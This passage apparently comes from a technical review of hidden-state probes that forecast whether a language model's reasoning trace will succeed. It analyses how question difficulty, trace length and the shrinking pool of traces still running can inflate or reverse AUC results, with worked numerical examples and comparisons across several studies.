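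In the example above, suppose that after more text, half of the prefixes with value 0.6 have moved to 0.9 and half to 0.3, while half of those at 0.4 have moved to 0.7 and half to 0.1. The average in each group must stay the same, because the earlier value already averaged over everything that could come next. But the values are now further apart, which raises the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.85, even though half of the traces have become less likely to succeed.

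Bachmann and colleagues prove that the prefix value, averaged over traces that end correctly, never falls from one token to the next. An average can rise while many individual curves dip, so their erratic curves don't contradict this result, although they describe the curves as going against it.

The argument concerns the best possible score computed from the whole prefix. A real probe's AUC can still fall as the prefix grows if, for instance, the probe reads only the latest token, has too little training data to use a longer input well, or relies on a direction whose meaning has changed. It can also fall because short traces leave the sample, so the set of traces is no longer fixed.

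A reversal therefore depends on the particular score or sample, and it can't show that information about the outcome has disappeared. Even if a frozen score ranks the same traces backwards at the end, a predictor can still use their midpoint scores.

### Failures that were once recoverable

Researchers can also use prefix values to study when a failed attempt went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with 144,000 traces per model on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. For each incorrect trace, they estimated the value at the start, after steps 1 and 2, and then after every second step. They used 8 continuations per prefix and repeated the estimate for some prefixes with 16.

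Since a value can dip and recover, they look ahead. The best reachable value at step $t$ is the highest prefix value at that step or any later one:

$$B_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

$B_t$ can only stay level or fall as the trace goes on. The *PIT step* is the first step at which $B_t$ is 0.1 or lower. If a trace sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong result, its value is high before the error and near zero afterwards, so the PIT step is the sign error.

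"PIT" is probably not an acronym. Subhnil and colleagues never expand it, and they cite *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which uses "first pit" for the step after which continuations are expected to fail. Subhnil and colleagues describe that paper's rule as picking the first step with the lowest estimated value. The rule picks the same step as their own definition in only 15% of cases for the 4B model and 13% for the 8B model.

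The definition divides incorrect traces into three types:

- A *capability gap* has a best reachable value of at most 0.1 from the start. These make up 56% of failures for the 4B model and 53% for the 8B model.
- A *PIT* is recoverable at first and becomes unrecoverable partway through. These are about 39% and 38%.
- A *near miss* stays recoverable at every prefix checked, yet ends in a wrong answer. These are about 5% and 9%.

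"Capability gap" is a strong term for the evidence, which is that almost no sampled continuation succeeded. Each continuation was limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts had a budget of about 16,000. A solution that needed 8,000 more tokens would have counted as a failure, so the limit may lower the estimates most near the start of a trace.

The PIT step is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a trace is already unrecoverable, with a true value of 0.05 at every remaining step. If the one greedy continuation among the eight fails, at least one of the seven random ones still succeeds about 30% of the time. A single success gives an estimate of 0.125, above the threshold, so the prefix is counted as recoverable. With 16 continuations, this takes two successes, which happens about 17% of the time. The last prefix wrongly counted as recoverable determines the PIT step, and if there are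 several, the last one tends to come late in the trace.

### Three kinds of training label

Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on final labels, on the success rates of the continuations, and on the PIT step. The probe trained on final labels, which they call the confidence probe, predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work, reaches 0.78 and 0.77. The gap is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance for crediting the hidden states.

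At the final step, the 8B confidence probe gives a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of PITs, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. A probe that perfectly tracked prefix values would instead score near misses higher than PITs, because a near miss still has an estimated value above 0.1 at the last prefix checked and a PIT does not. One plausible but untested explanation is that a trace that has settled on a wrong answer resembles one that has settled on a right answer, while a near miss still looks like a trace that has not settled on an answer.

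The confidence probe's prediction also barely changes when a trace becomes unrecoverable. For the 8B model, the predicted probability of success is 0.035 lower at the PIT step than at other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the difference from steps in a similar position is indistinguishable from zero.

Training on success rates should help, since the average of 8 or 16 draws is much less noisy than a single draw. The value probe, trained this way on PITs and near misses, separates the two types with an AUC of 0.91. This mostly shows that the probe fits its training target, because the two types differ by definition in their success rate at the last prefix. Its estimates at individual steps are poor. For the 4B model, they are off by 0.123 on average, while predicting zero every time would be off by only 0.104.

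Another classifier was meant to separate problems with capability gaps from problems with PITs. Its inputs are transcoder activations, which come from a separate network that re-expresses part of a layer's computation as many features, most of them inactive. For the 8B model, its AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without internal activations and 0.65 for the same classifier on ordinary hidden states. The classifier needs a finished, incorrect trace, so it can't forecast a trace's outcome.

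### Finding the step from length alone

PIT steps come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A rule that uses only a trace's number of steps can exploit this by always placing the PIT step at the same fraction of the length. Subhnil and colleagues fitted that fraction on other problems and counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of the PIT step.

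| Probe | Training label | Model | PITs tested | Probe hits | Length-rule hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe | PIT step | 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, second set of traces | PIT step | 4B | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe | Success rates | 4B | 205–242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label probe | Final answer | 4B | 205–242 per run | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe | Success rates | 8B | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

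No single probe beat the rule. The pointer probe came closest, with the advantage of reading the complete trace. Averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one way of weighting the training examples. The gain was 1.7 points under the other, and the interval included zero. The pointer probes therefore seem to detect a little more than length, but not enough for any one of them to be useful.

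A live probe also has to predict $B_t$ before the model has written all the steps it depends on. Two continuations of the same prefix can have different best reachable values, and no function of the prefix can match both. Subhnil and colleagues don't use this to explain their results, because they didn't measure how much the future values vary and the pointer probe sees the whole trace.

They attribute the probes' poor performance mostly to noisy labels. For the 4B model, steps located with 16 continuations agreed with a more thorough search 75% of the time, and those located with 8 agreed 64% of the time. When they labelled 815 PITs a second time with different numbers of continuations, 84 were classified as another type of failure. The misplaced token positions in their stored hidden states may also have hurt the probes. The length rule had to predict the same noisy labels, but if chance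 tends to make the labelled PIT steps later, some of the noise helps the rule.

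## Whether the probe reads the path or the difficulty of the problem

A rule that used only trace length located the PIT step about as well as the probes did. A probe that forecasts correctness can use a similar shortcut, the difficulty of the question. Models fail hard questions more often, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict many failures, even if it gives every attempt at a question the same score.

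### How difficulty alone produces a high AUC

Suppose a model gets easy questions right 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and a test set has equal numbers of traces from each. A score gives 1 to every trace from an easy question and 0 to every trace from a hard one. Of the correct traces, 80% come from easy questions, and of the incorrect ones, 80% come from hard questions. A random pair of one correct and one incorrect trace is therefore in the right order with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and tied with probability 0.32. Ties count half, so the pooled AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The within-question AUC is 0.50, because all attempts at a question have the same score.

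The pooled AUC would hardly change if the score also contained perfect information about the path. With 100 questions and ten traces for each, only 0.64% of the correct–incorrect pairs share a question. Ranking all those pairs correctly, without changing the comparisons between questions, would raise the pooled AUC from 0.800 to 0.803.

A system that samples several attempts at a hard question and keeps the one with the highest score gains nothing here, because all the scores tie and the attempt it keeps is still right 20% of the time. But the same score can help the system divide its compute among questions. If it has 100 easy questions, 100 hard ones and enough compute for 100 attempts, it solves 50 questions on average when it splits the attempts evenly between the two kinds and 80 when it uses them all on the easy ones. A system with more compute and a way to check answers might instead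 give the hard questions extra attempts, since the easy ones rarely need them.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured this benefit for agents, language models that work on a task over many turns with tools such as a code editor. They replayed recorded runs on 500 software tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens. Cycling through the tasks solved 53.0 of them on average. Ranking the tasks by another model's success rate on each task, divided by the average number of tokens the task used, solved 166.6. Some of that gain may come from the token averages, which they computed from the complete record and which a live system wouldn't have for new tasks. In a similar replay with a second model, aborting runs that looked likely to fail did no better than cycling through the tasks.

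### How well difficulty predicts real outcomes

Bulut tested the score described earlier, which rates each attempt only by the success rate of the other attempts at the same question. Its pooled AUC was 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876) on 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. For 92% of the problems, the score uses just one other attempt, so a better estimate of difficulty would probably raise the AUC. The AUC was 0.917 (0.875 to 0.938) on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B.

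The same kind of score reached an AUC of 0.945 on 80,036 coding-agent runs in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. Most of the early probes described above have lower AUCs. These probes may detect more than difficulty, but a high pooled AUC isn't enough to show it.

These scores need the outcomes of other attempts, which don't exist for a new question. A predictor that used only the text of the software issue and the name of its repository had an AUC of just 0.598 on the same agent runs. Difficulty therefore predicts success well when someone has measured it, but sometimes only weakly when a system has to infer it from the wording. Hidden states may allow a better estimate of difficulty than the wording does, since they reflect how this particular model processes the question.

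Signals computed from output probabilities have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs from the same question with pairs from different questions in 60 combinations of model, benchmark and certainty score. The AUC was higher for pairs from different questions in all 60, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in 47.

### Adding hidden states to a difficulty baseline

When a dataset has only one attempt per question, researchers can't compare attempts at the same question. They can still build a predictor from the question alone and test whether adding information from the trace improves its predictions.

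Bulut pre-registered such a test, fixing the analysis before seeing the test results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted 89 MATH problems once, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The baseline predictor used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple measurements of the problem text and which model made the attempt. The second predictor used the same information plus fifteen summaries of the attempt's first 512 tokens, which described how uncertain the model was about the next token and how its hidden states moved.

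On 33 attempts at 17 held-out problems, the AUC for final correctness rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (−0.054 to 0.167). In a secondary test of predicting whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the AUC fell by 0.090 (−0.213 to 0.033). Bulut then repeated both tests with windows of 128, 256, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Including the 512-token results, eight of the ten changes were negative, and every interval included zero.

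This is a weak null result. The interval for the main test includes a gain of 0.167, and only 13 attempts were still running at 2,048 tokens. The baseline ranked Gemma-4's attempts perfectly, so the added features could not improve the ranking. For Ministral-3, they raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76, but on only 17 attempts. The features were summaries, so a probe on the full hidden states might have detected a signal that the summaries left out.

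Kirin ran a larger test on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles with three options (true, false or unknown), and the model gave four sampled answers to each. The probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. In the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens, so the hidden states seemed to add 0.243.

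Most of that gain disappeared once the baseline included difficulty. The number of proof steps and the prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.686. With both in the baseline, the hidden states added 0.073 (−0.014 to 0.162). Kirin had also corrected how the combined predictor weighted its inputs, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

Kirin made this check after seeing the first result, so he tested difficulty again on 1,164 new puzzles with the analysis fixed in advance. A baseline using token confidence and six facts about the question had an AUC of 0.681, the hidden states alone had 0.683, and the two combined had 0.734. The gain over the baseline was 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109), measured on 735 answers, of which only 59 were wrong. This result is borderline, and it depended on how the software ordered questions of equal size when dividing them into cross-validation folds. The interval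 excluded zero in 16 of 31 possible orderings. The baseline was also stronger than any a live system could use, because one of the six facts was which option was correct.

A small gain over a difficulty baseline is weak evidence about whether the hidden states can be used to rank attempts at the same question. Pairs of such attempts may be so rare, as in the worked example, that ranking them much better hardly affects the pooled AUC.

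### Comparing attempts at the same question

Testing this directly requires many attempts at each problem. Bulut rebuilt David's early forecast using a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut fed the text back through a compressed copy of the model to recover approximate hidden states. On 1,024 attempts, a probe on the last four hidden states at token 4 had a pooled AUC of 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919), compared with the 0.84 David had reported.

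Bulut then applied the same probe to all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The within-question AUC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527), and it was indistinguishable from 0.5 at all ten positions tested, from token 4 to token 512. These averages give more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of pairs gives an AUC of 0.515 at token 4 (0.481 to 0.562).

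A result near 0.5 at token 4 was almost inevitable, because attempts at the same question have usually had little chance to diverge by then. The results at later positions are more informative.

The rebuild also matches David's experiment less well after the first few tokens. Its pooled AUC fell to 0.586 at token 16 and stayed between about 0.55 and 0.58 from token 32, whereas David's stayed around 0.8 until about token 100. Bulut attributes the drop to hidden states losing information about the question as the model writes. The two experiments differed in their models, decoding, mix of problems and token limits, any of which could have kept David's AUC high for longer. The rebuild is therefore good evidence about the forecast at token 4 but weaker evidence about David's results at later tokens.

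A probe trained across problems could also miss a real difference between attempts, because differences between problems dominate its training. After obtaining the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state to try to remove those differences. The within-question AUC was still 0.490 at token 4, reached 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) at token 32 and was between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. These probes are useful only as a diagnostic because each needs labeled attempts at the same problem. They worked well at token 4 for three of the 22 problems, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92, but those three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with little or no reasoning.

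He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, made the comparison on more models and tasks. They sampled 32 attempts per question from four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of puzzles about the order of three objects. A linear probe used the hidden states from four tokens at 15% of the trace. Averaged over the models, its AUC across questions and within questions was:

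- 0.68 and 0.55 on GSM8K
- 0.66 and 0.51 on MATH-500
- 0.72 and 0.52 on the puzzles

The individual within-question AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The highest came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where the AUC across questions was almost the same, at 0.63. He et al. give no confidence intervals, so it isn't clear whether that exception, or any of the small departures from 0.5, is more than noise.

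He and colleagues also checked whether an early probe might be detecting an answer the model had already worked out. For two models on GSM8K, they cut the traces at various points, added the words "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. Near the start, almost no completions were correct, yet a neural-network probe could already predict final correctness well, so it probably wasn't detecting a finished answer. It could still have been detecting either difficulty or path quality, because a model can choose a good approach long before it can state the answer. The probe's AUC first fell and then rose along the trace. They suggest that information about the question fades before information about the answer arrives. The early fall resembles the one in Bulut's rebuild.

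Agents show a similar gap. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Each model had attempted each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, ten times. On tasks with both successes and failures, the average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna (142 tasks) and 0.509 for Qwen (174 tasks). Only one of the many combinations of layer and turn was significant after correction for multiple tests, with an AUC of 0.551 for Qwen. The probes could identify the repository almost perfectly, so the hidden states did contain information about the task. For Laguna, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUC of about 0.554, so it could have missed a weaker signal.

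Only Kirin found a clear early signal within questions. On the second set of logic puzzles, there were 73 held-out pairs from 43 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, for an AUC of 0.740 (0.636 to 0.831), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin scored every answer with a probe that had not been trained on that answer's question, the number of pairs rose to 237 and the AUC was 0.71 (0.646 to 0.767). On the first set, the AUC was 0.68 across 209 pairs.

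In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier in the text than the correct one did. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. It may therefore be detecting that the model is about to answer quickly, which often leads to a mistake on these puzzles. Classifiers that used only the text did about as well, so the words contain much the same information.

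The finding did not extend to two other settings. On GSM8K, the AUC for the same model was 0.53 (0.450 to 0.613) across 253 pairs. On the logic puzzles with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model from which Ouro-RLTT was trained, the AUC was 0.57 (0.462 to 0.673) across 102 pairs.

### Why some results are positive

The table compares the within-question results. The last row comes from a different kind of probe, which He and colleagues trained directly on same-question pairs, with a separate direction for each phase of the trace.

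| Study | Model | Task | Point of forecast | Data with both outcomes | Within-question AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | Tokens 4 to 512 | 22 problems, 5,632 attempts | 0.48–0.53 |
| He and colleagues | Four models | GSM8K, MATH-500, puzzles | 15% of the trace | Up to 32 attempts per question | 0.49–0.62 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench | 1 to 10 turns | 142 tasks | 0.513 (average) |
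| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench | 1 to 10 turns | 174 tasks | 0.509 (average) |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT | Logic puzzles | Token 48 | 73 pairs | 0.740 |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT | GSM8K | Token 96 | 253 pairs | 0.53 |
| Kirin | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Logic puzzles | Token 32 | 102 pairs | 0.57 |
| He and colleagues | Four models | GSM8K, MATH-500, puzzles | Last step | Up to 32 attempts per question | 0.61–0.94 |

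Statistical power explains only some of the differences. Bulut's pre-registered test was too small to detect a moderate effect, and the result for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is inconclusive. But the rebuilt probe used thousands of attempts, and its upper limit at token 4 was 0.53, or 0.56 with the other weighting. The interval for Ouro-RLTT on GSM8K ends at 0.613, while the comparable interval for the logic puzzles starts higher, at 0.646. The signal therefore seems weaker on GSM8K.

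The point in the trace where the probe is applied matters more. In the study by He and colleagues, a probe trained on one greedy trace per question and applied at 25% of the trace has a within-question AUC of 0.57, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The same kind of probe applied just before the answer averages 0.72. The probe trained on same-question pairs averages 0.80 at the last step, but the last gain can't be attributed to the pairs alone, because this probe also trained on up to 32 attempts per question. By the last step, the working often contains the result, so the two later figures are weak evidence of how well a probe could forecast success at the midpoint.

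For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues saw the same rise with a predictor that used the agent's messages and actions instead of its hidden states. On 63,657 runs lasting at least ten turns, the within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The set of runs was fixed, so the increase can't be due to short runs dropping out of the sample.

However, position doesn't account for the result on the logic puzzles. Kirin limited responses to 448 tokens, so token 48 is at least a tenth of the way through, roughly comparable to the 15% point at which He and colleagues found almost no signal.

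**The task** is a more likely explanation there. An early signal can exist within a question only if failing attempts look different from the start. On the logic puzzles many of them do, because the model rushes to an answer. Ranking pairs of attempts by when each answer arrives, with the later one counted as better, gives an AUC of 0.78 on the puzzles but only 0.53 on GSM8K. The probe's AUC drops similarly, from 0.71 to 0.53. Two of the three problems on which Bulut found a strong early signal also had unusually short failures. The evidence for this explanation covers few cases and comes from analyses that both researchers ran after seeing their main results.

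If that is right, such a probe may not transfer well. On many mathematics problems, long solutions fail more often than short ones, so a probe that gives short solutions lower scores could favour the wrong attempts.

**The model** may matter too. Across 17 models of different strength, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict within a task when the model was stronger (correlation −0.66). The AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These individual values are very uncertain because the 1,000 pairs average only about 59 per model. The two Ouro models have the same size and architecture, yet their AUCs on the same set of puzzles differed by 0.149 (0.023 to 0.269). The early text may explain this difference. In most of the 20 openings that Kirin read, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was still adding invented options to the list in the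 prompt.

**Undecided outcomes** could produce a null result even with an ideal probe. Bulut also cut traces from the two small models at various points and sampled continuations. At 148 cuts, one to three of the first four continuations succeeded. After four more continuations, 55 of those cuts had three to five successes out of eight, which suggests that the outcome at many of them was undecided. The same may be true of the attempts in the rebuild at token 512, which is probably still early in most of those traces. If attempts at the same problem had nearly equal prefix values at that point, no probe could have ranked them much better than chance. Sampling continuations from the same prefixes would show whether the probe missed a signal or there was none to find.

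## How changes in the sample can reverse an AUC

An AUC can cross 0.5 even if every trace keeps its score, because the set of traces being compared can change. If the score ranks traces only slightly better than chance, a small shift is enough to push the AUC below 0.5. No published study appears to report one fixed hidden-state score with an AUC above 0.5 at the midpoint of a trace and below 0.5 at the end, so the case for such a reversal rests on this arithmetic and on a few measured results that come close to it.

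### The nearest measured cases

The closest result comes from He and colleagues. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a probe at 25% of the trace had a within-question AUC of 0.61, a probe at 80% had 0.68, and a probe just before the answer had 0.48. The three probes were trained separately, so these AUCs don't show how a single probe's score changes along the trace, and they have no confidence intervals. In the other eleven combinations of model and benchmark, the probe just before the answer did better than both earlier ones.

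The drop mattered for choosing answers. Qwen3-4B got 80.7% of the questions right when the probe at 80% chose among 32 attempts, and 58.7% when the probe just before the answer chose. But the late hidden states still contained useful information. On the same questions, the probe that He and colleagues trained on same-question pairs had an AUC of 0.91 at the last step.

In tests that use the same scoring method throughout, predictions instead improve as more of the trace is included. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) applies one scorer to the hidden states at each reasoning step and averages the scores over the first part of the trace. It uses 256 traces per question from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. As the average includes more steps, the correct trace scores higher than the incorrect one in a steadily larger share of same-question pairs. Furuya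 and Tanimura also found improvement with StALT, their untrained score, when they computed it on the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the tokens. At 75%, its performance was usually close to that on the full trace.

Both scores are averages over all steps so far, so accurate early scores could hide late scores that rank failed traces above successful ones. Neither study reports the AUC of the late steps alone.

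### When successful traces finish first

A live system can compare only the traces still running at a fixed token count. Suppose a probe scores 200 traces as either high or low at the midpoint, and half of them then finish.

| Score and outcome | All traces | Finished | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, correct | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| High, incorrect | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Low, correct | 40 | 10 | 30 |
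| Low, incorrect | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Among all 200 traces, a random correct trace scores higher than a random incorrect one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60. Among the 100 traces still running, whose scores have not changed, 10 of the 40 correct ones have a high score, compared with 30 of the 60 incorrect ones. A random correct trace now scores higher with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and ties with probability 0.5, so the AUC is 0.125 + 0.5/2 = 0.375.

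This could happen if a high score marks a direct approach to the problem. The model finishes quickly when that approach works, but backtracks and keeps writing when it fails, so most of the high-scoring traces that remain are failed attempts at the direct approach. The low-scoring traces were slower from the start, and many of them are still heading toward a correct answer.

It isn't enough for incorrect traces to run longer. With two score levels, the AUC is above 0.5 exactly when this odds ratio is above 1:

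$$\frac{\text{high correct} \times \text{low incorrect}}{\text{high incorrect} \times \text{low correct}}$$

The odds ratio starts at (60 × 60)/(40 × 40) = 2.25. The shares of traces still running, in the order of the table, are 1/6, 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2. They multiply the odds ratio by (1/6 × 1/2)/(3/4 × 3/4), or about 0.15, reducing it to 1/3. If correct traces finished sooner by the same proportion in both score groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the AUC would stay at 0.60. If finishing depended only on the score, the AUC could change but would stay on the same side of 0.5. A reversal requires correct traces to finish much sooner, relative to incorrect ones, when the score is high than when it is low.

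The reversed ranking is a problem for a system that has to act at the later point. Among the remaining traces, those with high scores succeed 25% of the time and those with low scores 50%, so dropping the low-scoring traces would remove the group more likely to succeed. The same 100 traces already had an AUC of 0.375 at the midpoint, before any of the others finished, so the reversal is not evidence that the meaning of the hidden states changed. If the finished traces stay in the comparison with their midpoint scores, the AUC is still 0.60.

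Comparing the same traces at both points therefore separates a change in the sample from a change in the score. The AUC of 0.375 for the traces still running later helps explain the reversal, but a live system couldn't have used it at the midpoint, because nobody knows then which traces will keep running.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by following a fixed set of agent runs to turn 10. They also report figures up to turn 20 for whichever runs were still going. In those figures, the within-task AUC rises from 0.599 at turn 10 to 0.653 at turn 20, while the number of runs falls from 63,657 to 35,554 and the number of model-task combinations with both outcomes falls from 885 to 620. Selection could account for some of this rise, since the fixed set covers only the first ten turns.

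A length limit can also restrict the sample before any analysis. To save memory, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens from their hidden-state tests on Laguna-XS.2, which left 142 of the 203 tasks with mixed outcomes. They removed these runs entirely instead of truncating them, so the remaining prefixes did not depend on the final length, but the results describe only the shorter runs.

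### The later decline in David's data

As David's sample shrank from 1,500 prefixes to 566, a growing share of the remaining prefixes came from hard questions, and after token 256 most were labeled "incorrect". He attributes the probe's decline over the same range to this change in the sample rather than to a weaker signal.

A pooled AUC can fall when easy questions drop out of the sample. In the earlier example, with success rates of 80% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, a score that only separated easy questions from hard ones had an AUC of 0.80. If 90 of 100 easy traces finish while 100 hard ones keep running, and the success rates among the remaining traces stay the same, the AUC drops to 0.63. Once no easy traces are left, it is 0.5. Losing easy questions can therefore remove a difficulty score's advantage, but it can't push the AUC below 0.5 by itself.

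Within both the easy group and the hard group, accuracy stays nearly constant as the prefix grows, which supports David's explanation. But in another check, the early AUC stayed above 0.84 when he kept only long traces. If losing the short traces had caused the decline, the long traces should have had a lower AUC from the start, unless the early probe was mainly predicting which of them would hit the token limit.

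The later estimates are also noisy. David set aside 20% of the data for testing, or about 113 prefixes at token 512. If 23 of those were correct and 90 incorrect, the AUC of an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 across samples. The refitted probe also had less training data at token 512, with only about 450 examples for up to 128 inputs. David reports a decline in AUC, which has several possible causes, but no AUC below 0.5.

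### Aligning traces by percentage of length

Comparing traces at a fixed fraction of their finished length, such as 50%, avoids the survivor problem, but the position of the cut then reveals how long each trace will be.

A probe can use this if the hidden state shows how much the model has written so far. In their agent data, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted length from hidden states with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98, so the predictions explained up to 98% of the variation in length. If incorrect traces tend to be longer, a probe at the halfway point can predict the outcome without detecting anything about the quality of the reasoning.

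They also measured how much this can inflate a result by rebuilding Automata, a published method that predicts failure from the sequence of an agent's actions. Its AUC was 0.630 at 25% of the finished run, 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text, and 0.571 at a fixed token count. Final length alone had an AUC of 0.614, so most of the apparent advantage of the 25% point probably came from length.

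Aligning traces by percentage can completely reverse the AUC even when the score has nothing to do with reasoning. This happens, for example, if the score falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0 at token 2,000 and then climbs back to 1 at token 4,000, whatever the model writes, and every correct trace is 1,200 tokens long while every incorrect trace is 3,200.

- At the halfway point, correct traces are at token 600 and score 0.7. Incorrect traces are at token 1,600 and score 0.2, so the AUC is 1.
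- At the end, correct traces score 0.4 and incorrect traces 0.6, so the AUC is 0.

At any fixed token, all the traces still running have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5 whenever they include both successful and failed traces. The reversal comes entirely from comparing traces at different token positions. Restricting the comparison to attempts at one question wouldn't prevent it, because those attempts also differ in length.

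He and colleagues align steps by percentage because "step 2" may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They set the number of phases to the most common number of steps and assign each step to the nearest phase. But this can also change the sample. With five phases, a three-step trace appears only in phases 1, 3 and 5, so phases 2 and 4 compare only longer traces. A very long trace can contribute several steps to one phase. The method is useful for studying finished traces, but its AUCs don't show how well a live system could forecast success.

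*Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of uncertainty scores for agents, divides each run into 11 equally spaced points. It drops runs with fewer than 11 steps, so every point includes the same runs, but the results don't cover shorter ones. The score at each point uses only information from earlier in the run, although the point's location depends on the run's final length. The study then averages the AUCs over 15 model-benchmark combinations, which could hide a reversal in any one of them.

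Testing a forecast at a fixed token count is safer, and the early result of Masoomi and colleagues also holds there. Sun and colleagues used the first few steps, which a live system could also locate. Their early features had an AUC of at most 0.63 on average, while the final number of steps alone reached 0.649, so even a modest leak of information about length could have predicted success as well as those features did.

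### How length enters geometric scores

Some hidden-state scores describe the shape of the states' path, which tends to change with the path's length. *Directness* is the distance between the first and last states divided by the total distance travelled. A straight path has a directness of 1. If each move has the same length and an independent random direction, a path of $T$ moves ends about $\sqrt{T}$ move lengths from its start, so its directness is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. That is 0.10 after 100 moves and 0.05 after 400, although both paths are equally random.

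*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures how much this matters. The researchers used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). They compared six reasoning models with related models that had no reasoning training, sampling five solutions per problem and recording a hidden state every ten tokens. They based the difficulty scale on the success rates of 32 models.

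On the programming problems, the raw correlation between difficulty and directness had a median of −0.73 for the reasoning models, so harder problems tended to have less direct paths. Gjølbye and colleagues then fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of length and kept the part of directness that length didn't explain. The correlation between difficulty and this part was +0.41, so for a given length, harder problems tended to have more direct paths.

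This change of sign is much less clear in mathematics, although they describe it as holding in all three domains. The corrected median in mathematics is +0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the others, so the relation mostly disappears. In satisfiability, both medians are positive, at +0.26 and +0.24.

The result also depends on how one corrects for length. A correction based on $1/\sqrt{\text{length}}$ agrees closely with the main one (rank correlation 0.96). The rank correlation with the main correction is about zero for a correction that takes logarithms of both quantities, and −0.62 for a comparison within groups of similar length. The difference between reasoning models and the others on programming problems remains under all four corrections, but its size varies.

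A second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, is supposed to be more stable, but its median correlation for the reasoning models ranges from −0.50 to −0.02. There is therefore stronger evidence that length distorts raw path measures than there is for any particular corrected value.

These correlations are with difficulty rather than correctness, but they show how an AUC for correctness could reverse. Models fail more often on harder problems, so raw directness might predict success across problems with an AUC above 0.5, while length-corrected directness has an AUC below 0.5. Both AUCs could be right because the two scores make different comparisons. Length depends partly on difficulty and on how the attempt went, so correcting for it can remove useful information along with the distortion.

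The raw relation between length and success can depend on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that a given agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones. When different agents attempted the same task, that relation often reversed. A length-sensitive score could therefore correlate positively with success in one sample and negatively in another just because one of them contains several agents.

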